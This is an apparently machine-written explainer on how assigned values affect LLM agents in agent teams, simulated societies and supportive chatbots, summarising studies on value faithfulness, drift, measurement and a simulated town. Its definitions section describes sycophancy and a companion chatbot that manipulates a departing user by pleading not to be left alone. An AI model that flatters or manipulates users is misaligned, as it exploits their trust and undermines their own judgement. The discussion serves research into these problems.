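# How the values of LLM agents shape their behaviour in agent teams, simulated societies and supportive chatbots

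## What values mean for an LLM agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it receives. Developers turn one into an LLM agent by letting it act over several steps, usually with a memory of earlier steps and a set of actions such as sending a message or opening a file. Its instructions are written in plain language and can include values, which are broad, lasting priorities, such as security or benevolence, that guide choices across situations.

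An LLM agent's instructions might include the line "Give benevolence priority over your other values." This line doesn't specify a task, and its effect on the agent's behaviour depends on where the agent works.

Suppose the agent reviews a budget that a second agent drafted, and a third agent writes the final version from the draft and the review. This is a multi-agent system, in which several agents read and respond to one another's outputs. A benevolent reviewer may work harder to repair the draft, but it may also word its criticism so gently that an error stays in the final version.

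Researchers also build generative agent societies, which are simulated towns where agents interact over many simulated days. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one in *Human Values Matter* that starts with 25 residents. The residents work in shared factories and must each consume resources every day. Those who run out drop out of the population. Residents can also give resources away or attack one another. The benevolence line can affect whether an agent with a small surplus feeds a neighbour that is about to run out. If every resident has the same line, it can affect how the whole town fares.

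The third setting is the supportive chatbot, which people use for advice, emotional support or companionship. If a user writes that her sister has stopped answering her calls, the agent might acknowledge the hurt and ask what happened. According to *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026), text can reflect empathy and curiosity in these ways. The agent might also agree with every complaint about the sister, which would feel kind but be poor advice. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

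### What can go wrong

Manipulation means influencing people or agents by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons. For example, a companion chatbot that answers "goodnight" with a plea not to be left alone is manipulating the person, because the plea exploits their kindness and gives them no reason to stay. This is manipulation whether or not anyone designed the chatbot to do it.

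Homogenisation is a loss of variety in a population's values, opinions or expression. A simulated town may include a devout farmer and a secular student, each with a careful biography, yet both may produce the same mild paragraph about the retirement age because the same backbone model (the LLM that runs an agent) generates their text. Training can contribute to homogenisation. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, note that methods which learn from human ratings tend to settle on majority preferences and can push minority views aside, a problem some researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

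Miscalibrated trust is trust that is higher or lower than the trusted party's reliability warrants. A user trusts a chatbot too much if they follow its advice on a drug dose because it sounds warm. An agent trusts a colleague too little if it discards the colleague's correct figures because the colleague professes different values. Anthropomorphic language, which suggests that a chatbot has feelings, a body or a personal history, could plausibly add to excessive trust because, as Arora and colleagues point out, people form bonds with systems that merely seem to have agency.

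### Schwartz's circle of values

"Benevolence" has a technical meaning in much of this research, which borrows its vocabulary from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *Basic Human Values* treats values as goals that a person finds desirable in all kinds of situations, that differ in importance, and that guide the person's behaviour. Norms and attitudes, by contrast, usually concern a particular act or object. How a person ranks their values matters as much as which values they hold. Schwartz (2022) stresses that almost any act bears on several values at once, so the trade-off between them guides behaviour. The phrase "priority over your other values" is therefore an important part of the agent's instruction, because it tells the agent how to make that trade-off.

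Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, the demands of coordinating with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. The rows below follow the order of his circle, where the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Central goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
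| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would harm others or break norms | Conservation |
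| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Adjacent values on the circle share a motivation. Achievement sits beside power because seeking personal success and seeking authority over others tend to strengthen each other. Values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping someone in need (achievement against benevolence), and a taste for novelty undermines old customs (stimulation against tradition). Among the four groups, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition on the outer rim because it conflicts more strongly with the values opposite. People can hold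 conflicting values, but they pursue them in separate acts, at different times and in different settings.

The circle also predicts that if a behaviour is most strongly associated with one value and least with another, its association with the remaining eight should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, from the first value to the second. A prompt that raises the agent's benevolence should therefore also raise its universalism somewhat and lower its power and achievement. This assumes the circle holds for language models. Schwartz found support for it in samples of people from 67 nations, and he explains it partly by bodily needs that an LLM does not have. A model trained on human writing may well reproduce the pattern anyway, but researchers have to test this.

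In the table, benevolence concerns the in-group, the people with whom one is in frequent contact, while universalism extends to everybody. This distinction matters for the agent at the start. Read narrowly, its in-group would be the other agents in the work team and the user in the support chat, and neither group includes the sister.

### The World Values Survey map

Schwartz's theory starts from what individuals rank highly, while another framework that recurs in work on simulated societies began as a way to compare countries. The World Values Survey, an international network of social scientists, has interviewed national samples since the early 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to draw a map with two axes.

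The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to World Values Survey's *Values Change the World*, societies near the traditional pole give great weight to religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, and they reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to go with hostility to foreigners. Self-expression values include tolerance of foreigners and gay people, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in political decisions. They become more common where people have grown up taking survival for granted, and parents' priorities for what to teach their children shift from hard work towards imagination and tolerance.

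The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the horizontal axis slightly differently, as the degree to which people plan their lives free of obligations to kin. It also describes the movement of richer and better educated populations towards secular and self-expressive values as moral progress, but readers can use the map without accepting that judgement.

The two frameworks use some of the same words with different meanings. The map's traditional pole includes national pride and deference to authority, so it is broader than Schwartz's tradition value. The meaning of a result about "traditional" agents therefore depends on which framework the experimenters used.

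A country's position on the map is an average of people who differ widely. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) therefore starts from individual respondents. It converts each person's answers to the ten survey questions behind the map into a level (high, medium or low) on each axis. Each respondent then becomes a persona, a prompt that describes the person an agent should play.

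### Universal, national and organisational values

An agent at work also has to respect laws, professional standards and a company's own rules, which neither framework sets out to cover. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 200 publications, sorts values by how widely they apply. The macro level covers universal ethics, for which the survey draws on Schwartz's theory. The meso level covers the values of nations, cultures and industries, such as the expectation in medicine that an AI system be safe and explainable. The micro level covers the values of a single organisation and the task it has set.

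In principle, higher levels of values constrain lower ones, but the levels can conflict. For example, a company may want its recruitment agent to match candidates to jobs quickly, but the quickest method may reproduce the bias in its past hiring, violating both the country's labour law and a near-universal norm of fairness. Zeng and colleagues cite Amazon's résumé-screening system, which the company abandoned after it discriminated against female applicants. They argue that such a system should secure legality, equality and privacy before it optimises its matches. Values also conflict within one level when a system serves several countries with different rules.

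The survey leaves out the values of individuals. That may be a reasonable simplification for hiring software, but it is a gap for simulated societies, where a persona has one person's priorities, and for supportive chatbots, where the conversation depends on what one user cares about.

### How values get into an agent

An agent gets most of its values before anyone writes a prompt. After a model has learned to predict text, developers shape how it answers through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written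 list of principles, and later judges pairs of answers itself, which replaces much of the human comparison. All of these procedures can teach a value such as benevolence without mentioning it. For example, a model will learn gentleness if raters keep preferring the gentler of two answers.

Value induction means getting a model to express one chosen value, through training, prompting or both. Arora and colleagues start from existing collections of preference pairs, each with a user's question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A second language model lists the values each answer expresses. To train for honesty, they keep only the pairs in which exactly one answer expresses honesty, and if that answer was the rejected one, they swap the labels. They then fine-tune the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred answers more likely relative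 to the rejected ones. Because values are related, training on one may change others as well.

Prompting does not change the model itself. A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, can tell the model to express a value. A persona also describes a person who holds that value. The personas used by Atif and colleagues include age, country, religion, work, a short biography and a manner of arguing. Prompts suit simulated societies because one backbone model can play many residents with different values. They also let experimenters set the value prevalence, the share of the population that receives a given value, as Zhang and colleagues do.

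Less obviously, memory can give an agent values that no designer wrote down. In the simulation by Atif and colleagues, a model summarises each conversation and estimates its effect on the agent's position on the two axes. That summary then goes into the prompt for the next conversation.

Experiments have to separate the values someone assigns to a model from those it shows by default. Lau and colleagues study defaults by asking models what an AI system needs in order to function well, without assigning any values. Zhang and colleagues assign values, but they also run the town without any value prompt and measure how far each prompt shifts the model's existing tendencies. Without such a baseline, an experimenter can't tell whether an instruction to be benevolent made an agent kind, since the same model might have been just as kind without it. An instruction to prize power is a harder test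 if the model tends not to prize it by default, and experiments have to establish whether assigned values affect a model's behaviour at all.

### How researchers measure them

Schwartz describes human values as beliefs that become charged with emotion when activated. Most researchers who study LLMs make no such claim about models. Lau and colleagues treat generated text as behaviour and draw no conclusions from it about inner states, and Arora and colleagues define AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text. The safer term is "value orientation", which refers to the pattern of values that an agent expresses in its words and actions, without implying that it has inner convictions.

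The easiest way to measure that pattern is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. Zhang and colleagues use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, one of the two main instruments for Schwartz's theory, to check the effect of their prompts. A questionnaire records a model's answers to direct questions, outside any task and with nobody disagreeing. The scores can readily be compared with human scores, but whether they mean the same thing is disputed, because many items assume a person with tastes and pleasures.

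Judged text comes closer to ordinary use. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or labels the outputs of other models. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, use one on agents that see one another's answers. They take 56 specific values from the Schwartz Value Survey, the other main instrument, and write ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour for each, some in favour of the value and some against it. The judge scores every answer from 0 to 10, the experimenters invert the scores on the questions against the value, and the agent's score is the average:

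y = (1/10) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀)

Suppose an agent scores 8 on each of the five questions that favour the value and 3 on each of the five that oppose it. The 3s are reversed to 7s, so the agent's average score for that value is 7.5. Since every agent gets a score each time it responds, the experimenters can follow a value from one agent to the next. Other studies have the judge label free conversation in which nobody asked about values. Both methods measure values as another model interprets them, so a judge that mistakes politeness for benevolence will carry that error into the results.

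Actions are the third kind of evidence. In the town of Zhang and colleagues, an agent can give to, attack or merge with others while its own supplies run down, so being generous uses up resources it needs, whereas endorsing generosity on a questionnaire does not. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) directly compares the values a model states with the actions it generates in cultural and social scenarios. An agent might endorse benevolence on a questionnaire, write kindly to its neighbours and keep its surplus, and all three measurements would be correct. Actions also need interpreting, because the same gift can express care for a hungry neighbour or secure an ally for a later attack. Researchers have to read the agent's messages alongside its actions to tell which it is.

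## Do agents express the values they are assigned?

An agent may not express the values its prompt assigns. Atif and colleagues study value faithfulness, which is how far an agent expresses its assigned values when it first interacts, and value drift, which is the change in its expressed values over repeated interaction. Both matter when simulating a town of devout farmers and secular students, for example, because the agents' values need to differ at the start and remain different.

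### A test with 1,238 personas

The researchers drew their personas from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covers about 90,000 people in 66 countries. They left out respondents with missing details and regions with too few respondents, then sampled 1,238 people from eight cultural regions. Each persona's communication style sets how hard the agent tries to persuade others and how open it is to their views. The researchers assigned these styles at random so that they would not depend on culture.

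Each conversation paired two agents from the same occupational group but different cultures. The five groups had three topics each, including water limits for farmers, trade unions in retail and the retirement age. The agents played members of a social-media group who privately discussed a claim that one member had posted. Before each reply, which could be at most 30 words, an agent estimated the other's values, rated how compelling the other's position was, decided whether to adapt or defend its own position, and considered whether to change its values. The dataset holds 3,895 conversations, about six for each persona. The backbone models were GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, a small model with openly available weights. The first two were already old when the paper appeared.

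An LLM judge, Gemini-3-Flash, then read what each agent had said and rated the agent on a five-point scale for each axis, for example from strongly traditional through balanced to strongly secular-rational. The judge rated the agent's first two conversations to measure faithfulness, then its whole history to measure drift, which is any difference between the two ratings. The strict rule counts a persona assigned traditional values as faithful only if the judge rates it as leaning or strongly traditional. The lenient rule also accepts a balanced rating.

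| Model | Faithful (strict) | Faithful (lenient) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

In every model, more than half of the personas failed the strict rule at the start, and few changed afterwards. A persona that belongs at one pole fails the lenient rule only if it lands on the opposite side of the axis. But both rules are worded for personas at the poles and don't define what counts as faithful for one in the middle. About a fifth of the sample belonged in the middle on both axes, so the failures probably include moderate personas that sounded committed to one side, as well as personas that switched sides.

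### Which personas failed

A persuasive style was the most consistent predictor of failure. In a regression that also included demographic details and assigned values, it multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by about 3.3 in Gemini and Gemma and by 5.0 in GPT-4o. Multiplying the odds by five would turn an even chance of failing into about five in six. Atif and colleagues assigned the styles at random, so the instruction to persuade probably caused the difference. They conjecture that the instruction activates general habits of argument from training, which override the persona's values.

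Other predictors varied by model. Gemini was less faithful with working-class and lower-class personas, Gemma was less faithful with men, and GPT-4o was more faithful with Latin Americans. All three models were more faithful with personas at either pole of either axis than with the reference group, which must be the personas in the middle. Moderate personas were therefore the hardest to play, or at least the hardest for the judge to recognise.

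The researchers also ran a smaller simulation with 82 personas that had values but no age, country, religion or other demographic details. Strict faithfulness rose to 71.0% in GPT-4o, 68.3% in Gemini and 39.0% in Gemma. The demographic details in the larger simulation came from real people who held the assigned values. Even so, it seems that the models associated these details with different views, and that this made them follow the instructions less closely.

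The true gain may be smaller than these figures, because the 82 personas covered all combinations of values evenly. Only about one in nine was moderate on both axes, compared with one in five in the main sample, and a sample with fewer moderates would have scored better even with full biographies. Strict drift also rose slightly, to between 3.7% and 8.5%, but that is only three to seven of the 82 personas.

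### Why stable agents can still form the wrong population

The final populations differed a lot from the survey sample. Personas with traditional values and a strong emphasis on survival made up 10.3% of the sample, but in its final ratings the judge placed 18.4% of GPT-4o's agents, 37.2% of Gemini's and 39.2% of Gemma's in that group. Most of the agents that moved into the group had started with traditional values and a middle position on the survival axis. The share of agents that were moderate on both axes fell from 19.8% to 13.0% for GPT-4o, 7.7% for Gemini and 6.6% for Gemma. Some combinations that were rare in the survey, such as secular values with an emphasis on survival, became more common.

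These shifts are compatible with drift rates below 7% because the two measures use different starting points. Drift compares an agent's first two conversations with its whole history. The population figures compare the values on its persona sheet with its final rating, so they also capture agents that never expressed their assigned values. For example, if 12 of a town's 20 assigned moderates sound anxious about economic security from their first conversation onward, the population figures show 12 fewer moderates, but drift is zero.

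Atif and colleagues' figures give little support for their claim that repeated interaction can distort the population. With Gemma, the share of personas in the traditional and survival-minded group grew by 29 percentage points, but only 6.4% of personas drifted, so most of the growth must date from the first two conversations.

The topics may also have contributed. Unemployment benefits, crop prices and the retirement age are questions of economic security, and a person with moderate values might well talk about security when discussing them. The original survey respondents did not discuss the same claims, so the experiment can't separate bias in the models from an effect of the topics. The run with 82 personas without biographies helps only partly to separate the two. On the same kind of topics, GPT-4o kept its share of moderates in that run, while Gemini and Gemma still lost theirs.

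### How much depends on the judge

Two people from different cultural backgrounds rated 40 of the conversations to check the judge. Agreement between the human ratings and Gemini-3-Flash's was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it was only 0.10. Gemini-3-Flash also agreed much better with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35), so part of the problem is that people differ in which values they see in a conversation. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate and put more weight on the contrast between frequent early failure and rare later drift.

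An unreliable judge could exaggerate that contrast. If it misreads a polite farmer as secular in every conversation, it will rate the farmer as unfaithful but stable. The judge also gave both ratings in a single response after seeing the whole history, including the first two conversations, which could have pulled the ratings together. The instructions to the agents could have had the same effect, because they described values as "deeply ingrained" and slow to change. These problems don't account for all of the early failure, since the same judge found most of GPT-4o's personas faithful when they had no biographies, but they make the low drift rates weaker evidence of stability.

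The conversations looked fairly human by some measures. The researchers compared them with OUMDials, a collection of human discussions on similar subjects, using labels for what each utterance does, such as agreeing or asking for an opinion. On a scale where 1 means identical, GPT-4o's agents had an average similarity to one another of 0.86 in how they used these kinds of utterance, so they were more alike than the human speakers. Gemini's agents were about as varied as the people, and Gemma's were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.63.

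The human speakers were more alike in content (0.73) than any model's agents (below 0.6). This may only reflect the range of topics in the simulation, because GPT-4o and the human speakers both scored above 0.75 when the researchers compared conversations on the same topic. In any case, Gemma's agents had the most varied style and the lowest faithfulness, so variety in how agents talk is poor evidence that they hold varied values.

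### Studies that report better control

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, reach a much more favourable result. They gave seven models, from Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B, a short prompt for each of Schwartz's ten values, such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a description of that value. Each model then answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire and five questionnaires about behaviour, 100 times per prompt, for a total of over five million questions.

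To compare the models with people, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair of values rises and falls together across the answers. They turned these correlations into a map of ten points, where related values are close together, and did the same with human data. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible. The similarity score is

S = 1 − d

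where d is the misfit that remains, between 0 and 1. Multiplied by 100, the models' average scores ranged from 74 to 87, and all of them reproduced Schwartz's circle. The links between values and reported behaviour were also similar to human ones, with average correlations between 0.46 for Llama-3-8B and 0.68 for Qwen3-235B. The fit was best for a game about giving to charity and worst for a scale of everyday helpfulness, where Llama-3-8B showed no resemblance to people at all.

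These scores measure only how values relate to each other, so they can be good even when a population holds some values too strongly or too weakly. If every simulated person rated security one point too high, the correlations and S would not change. This method therefore cannot detect errors like the shift towards survival values in the simulation by Atif and colleagues. The prompts also build in much of the contrast between values, since each describes a person devoted to one value in words from the same theory as the questionnaire.

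The tasks differ too. An agent in the survey-based simulation had to express two value positions, a biography, a style of arguing and a memory of earlier conversations while answering a partner who disagreed, all in 30 words. Yehudai and colleagues gave their models one strong value and a direct question. Both studies contain evidence that these differences matter. In the simulation, faithfulness rose when agents had no biographies. Yehudai and colleagues found weaker control when they made the value implicit, replacing its description with a questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in. The average correlation with human behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B still performed well in the implicit version, while Flan-T5-XXL and Qwen3-235B mostly did not.

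Moderates, people with no single dominant value, also needed special treatment here. Human studies suggest that they make up to 53% of the population. Yehudai and colleagues built several artificial populations and came closest to human data when they represented moderates with a model given no value prompt. A questionnaire doesn't show whether such a model would also talk like a moderate person.

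### Training on what people did

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, argue that prompting is the wrong way to make agents act on assigned values. They asked GPT-4o to play an IT worker who values self-direction highly and pleasure somewhat, and who has just finished an exhausting day. When pleasure was set at 0.5 or below on their scale, the agent went to the gym almost every time, and at 0.6 it still went 93% of the time. They consider this unrealistically rigid, although they had no human choices to compare it with in this example.

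Their alternative learns from over 1.1 million records of 15,571 people, consisting of reviews on Yelp, comments on Reddit and location check-ins on Foursquare. They first fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate these records, then train it with preference pairs that favour subtle behaviour over caricature. In a new situation, this model proposes several possible actions. A separate network, the verifier, has learned from human records which actions go with which values in which contexts, and it gives each candidate action a score:

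sᵢ = f(aᵢ, C, V)

Here aᵢ is the action, C is the context and V is the person's value profile. The agent carries out the action with the highest score. The same person can therefore go to the gym on a quiet Sunday and straight home after a hard Monday without any change in the profile.

The researchers compared this agent with prompted GPT-4o-mini agents on users held out of the training data. The spread of values in this agent's simulated population was within about 1% of the spread in the real one. A prompted agent that only played a role produced a spread 10% too wide. Asking for explicit reasoning about the person's psychology made the simulated people more extreme and more alike, with a spread 35% below the human level after two rounds of reasoning and 41% below after four.

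The new agent also predicted individuals' behaviour better, but its training on human records accounts for much of this. It predicted the correct rating for 47% of reviews, compared with 35% for the role-playing agent, and the correct location in 32% of cases, compared with 5%. The same small model, fine-tuned but without the verifier, scored 43% and 23%. The new agent was slightly worse at predicting the sentiment of reviews than the agents that reasoned through prompts.

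The measurement of values also calls for some caution. Zhang, Sun and colleagues criticise LLM judges for sharing the biases of the agents they assess, but the tool they use to infer values from text, which some of them developed, also uses an LLM. They used it both to label values for their system and to evaluate the result. They respond that real human actions, not the tool's output, are the final standard in training. This holds for predictions of ratings and locations, which can be checked against records, but less so for the spread of values.

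These results are consistent with the high failure rates in the survey-based simulation. A prompt that states one value can shift a model's answers in a human-like pattern, and training on human records can bring its behaviour closer to that of particular people, but neither result shows that a prompt alone can make an agent represent a moderate, traditional shop worker from a particular country.

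### The gap between stated values and advice

A model may endorse a value without acting on it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether asking a model to reason first would make it more likely to act on the values it endorses. Earlier work such as *Mind the Value-Action Gap* mostly used multiple-choice settings, so Rakshit and colleagues collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice and removed any explicit mention of values. They assigned the models no values and compared what each model endorsed with what it then wrote.

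Each model first stated whether advice in a given situation should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote one reply immediately ("fast thinking") and another after writing out four steps of reasoning (the slow version). An LLM judge identified which values each reply encouraged or discouraged.

One of the measures is the distance between stated and expressed values:

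D = (1/20) × (|v₁ − a₁| + |v₂ − a₂| + … + |v₁₀ − a₁₀|)

Each v is the score for a value in the model's statement, and each a is the score for the same value in its reply. The score is +1 if the text encourages the value, 0 if it is neutral or doesn't mention it, and −1 if it discourages it. Suppose a model states that advice to the woman whose sister has stopped calling should encourage benevolence and self-direction, but its reply encourages benevolence and security. Self-direction and security each differ by one point, so D is 2/20, or 0.1. Unlike D, the main measure, macro-F1, is higher when agreement is better. It scores how well the reply matches each of the three labels and averages the results.

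GPT-4o scored 0.451 with fast thinking and 0.422 with slow thinking on the full dataset. On a common sample of 500 situations, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.477 to 0.432) and Qwen3-8B (from 0.442 to 0.399), but it raised the score of Gemini-3-Flash (from 0.477 to 0.498). Random labels would have scored about 0.30, so the replies reflected the models' stated values to some extent. Rakshit and colleagues call it pseudo-deliberation when reasoning invokes the right values but doesn't bring the reply into line with them.

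GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its written reasoning but left them out of its reply, whereas security and universalism were more likely to appear in the reply too. The researchers suspect that post-training teaches models to favour socially acceptable values in their final replies. This would fit the finding that a model can discuss ambition and still give cautious advice, but they did not compare models before and after post-training.

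Part of the gap may come from how it is measured. If a model has seven values to encourage, it can't easily fit them all into a short, natural reply. Leaving one out is not the same as acting against it, but an absent value counts as neutral, so omission still lowers agreement. Macro-F1 also gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, so a value that the model almost always endorses, such as benevolence, can score near the random level even if most replies express it. The comparison between fast and slow thinking is therefore more informative than the absolute scores, though slow replies might also leave out more values without being less faithful to them.

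Rakshit and colleagues built a system of several LLM agents that finds and repairs these mismatches. One version repairs the finished reply. An extractor lists the values in it, an auditor compares them with the values the model stated, a planner drafts instructions for changes, and a rewriting agent carries them out. The system keeps the new reply if it matches the stated values at least as well as the old one. A second version repairs the reasoning and generates a new reply from it, and a third repairs both the reasoning and the reply.

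Repairing the reply worked best on the automatic measure. Two rewrites of the reply raised GPT-4o's score from 0.451 to 0.577, while two repairs of its reasoning raised the slow score only from 0.432 to 0.444. The repair system and the final evaluation detect values with the same method, so a rewrite could score well just by satisfying that method. Human annotators therefore compared pairs of replies without being told which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the repaired reply to the fast original in 65% to 68% of cases. When both reasoning and reply were repaired, they preferred the result to the slow original in 71% to 72% of comparisons.

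A system like this makes a model's replies match its stated values, whatever they are. In a supportive chatbot, it would not determine whether those values were good ones to encourage.

### Do questionnaires measure anything stable?

The dispute about questionnaires is partly about whether "stable" means that answers survive a change of wording or that answers to different questions fit together. Rakshit and colleagues found some evidence that answers survive rewording. When they varied the prompt that asks for stated values, GPT-4o-mini's answers were about 92% consistent. The circles that Yehudai and colleagues found are better evidence that answers to different questions fit together, at least for models with a value prompt.

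Stability across conversations is harder to establish. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge work by Kovač and colleagues (2024) in which the preceding conversation heavily influenced the values models expressed. They also cite Moore and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues (both 2024) for mixed findings on whether models hold consistent values. A person's answers can change with their mood too, but a model can switch from playing a devout farmer to playing a secular student within seconds. A questionnaire might therefore measure the role the model is playing at that moment and poorly predict what it will do in another role.

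Zhang, Sun and colleagues object to self-reports more generally, because respondents may answer to make a good impression. They prefer to infer values from reviews, comments and other behaviour. Their objection applies especially to a model that has learned from human ratings to give acceptable answers. But the low agreement between judges in the survey-based simulation shows how much such inferences can depend on the choice of judge.

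A score's usefulness depends on what it predicts. Psychologists have studied how people's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire relate to their donations, voting and everyday choices. Yehudai and colleagues found related patterns in LLMs, but nearly all of their behavioural measures were also questionnaires, so the results mainly show that a model's answers to one questionnaire fit its answers to another. In the advice experiment, stated values predicted the content of replies better than chance but far from perfectly. A questionnaire can therefore be a reasonable check on whether a value prompt had any effect, but a weak basis for claims about how the agent will treat another agent or a user.

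### What simulations can claim about human societies

Researchers simulate people with LLMs because experiments with real people are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) discusses supporters of the method, including Anthis and colleagues (2025), who consider it promising if researchers can manage its problems with bias and diversity. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of thousands of real survey respondents and found that it reproduced many of the links between background, attitudes and voting. Researchers could also use such simulations to try out a hypothesis before testing it on people, as Yehudai and colleagues suggest for their value prompts.

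Bisbee and colleagues (2024) raised doubts about this kind of evidence. According to Wu and colleagues, Bisbee's team found that ChatGPT could approximate average opinions in an American election survey, but its simulated respondents varied much less than real ones. Statistical analysis of the simulated answers sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from analysis of the human answers. The same prompt also produced different distributions of answers at different times, which makes such results hard to reproduce.

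Validation was a problem before LLMs. Agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow rules and affect one another, go back to the 1970s. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation showed how a divided city can arise from simple individual preferences. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, explain that social scientists criticised many later models for oversimplifying people and for being too loosely connected to real data. LLM agents address the oversimplification, because they can remember, argue and tell stories. But they may make the weak connection to data worse, since nobody can easily trace why a model produced a given action, and the same input can lead to different outputs.

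A further difficulty is that LLMs are trained on the scientific literature, so a simulation that seems to rediscover a social phenomenon may only be repeating a description of it. If LLM agents sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods, for example, this could be because of their interactions or because the model was trained on texts about Schelling's work on segregation. Larooij and Törnberg also find that studies often rely on face validity, meaning that the behaviour looks right to an observer. This is a weak test when the text is fluent. The conversations in the survey-based simulation were coherent even though most of the personas expressed the wrong values.

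Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that better personas would not be enough to simulate a society, because real outcomes also depend on institutions, incentives and what people get to see. The same users might behave differently under another moderation policy or recommendation algorithm, and a simulation that only passes messages between agents can't represent such a change properly. Small technical decisions, such as who speaks first or how much an agent remembers, can also affect the outcome. A researcher who ignores these decisions may attribute their effects to the agents' values.

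Wu and colleagues propose limits on what researchers claim from simulations. They distinguish between a simulated population's average behaviour and its variance, the spread around that average. In a game where players guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers but gave the less common ones far too rarely. Wu and colleagues would accept such a simulation as evidence about broad collective patterns, but they would be cautious about exact proportions and would not interpret the path of any single agent. If the average itself is wrong, they doubt that researchers can learn much about the human population from the simulation.

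How much variance a study needs among its agents depends on its question. A study of whether a market settles at some price may need little, whereas a study of polarisation or tipping points depends on people who differ from the majority. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential studies and found that 14 compared their results with a human or empirical baseline. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and most of those nine found less than in people. Nine studies had questions that required high variance, but only four of them checked both the average and the variance. Most of the 21 limited their conclusions to broad patterns, so inadequate checking was a more common weakness than exaggerated claims.

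By these standards, the simulated population of Atif and colleagues could not support an estimate of how many people hold traditional or survival values, because its averages moved away from the survey's. Checking the variance alone might not reveal that the population also lost moderates and gained rare combinations of values, since these changes together can leave the overall spread the same or even increase it. A study that depends on moderates, such as one testing whether they calm a dispute between the extremes, would have to count the agents who express moderate values in conversation before the dispute begins.

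## Experiments that change the values of a whole agent community

A simulated town can be informative without resembling a human one. Researchers can run the same town several times with the same rules and backbone model, change only the value in the residents' prompts, and attribute any consistent difference to that change. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, and not only as simulations of human society. On this view, researchers can ask whether a town of benevolent agents survives without having to show that people would behave the same way.

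The town that Zhang and colleagues built allows this kind of experiment. They call it CIVA, short for Community of Interactive and Value-influenced Agents.

### How the town works

In the main experiments, GPT-4o runs all 25 residents. Each starts with seven to nine units of cash and needs about one unit a day to stay in the population. Every day, a resident writes a short private note on its situation, exchanges messages of up to 20 words with residents it can see, chooses its actions, and summarises the day. It remembers only the last three days.

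A resident has one main action a day. It can take or keep a job in a factory, pay to explore the town, pay to raise a new resident in return for a share of the newcomer's wages, or do nothing. It can also make a gift, attack someone, or propose that its factory absorb another one.

An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker is richer than the target:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(attacker's cash − target's cash)))

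A resident who attacks an equally rich resident has a 50% chance of success, and being two units richer raises the chance to 88%. A successful attacker takes all the target's cash, and the target leaves the population. A failed attack has no consequence for the attacker unless the intended victim remembers it and retaliates.

Wages depend on how many residents work in the same factory. A factory with n workers has an efficiency of

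η(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (n − 6)))

The factory's output is its capacity multiplied by this efficiency, and its workers share that output equally. The three factories have a total capacity of 25 units.

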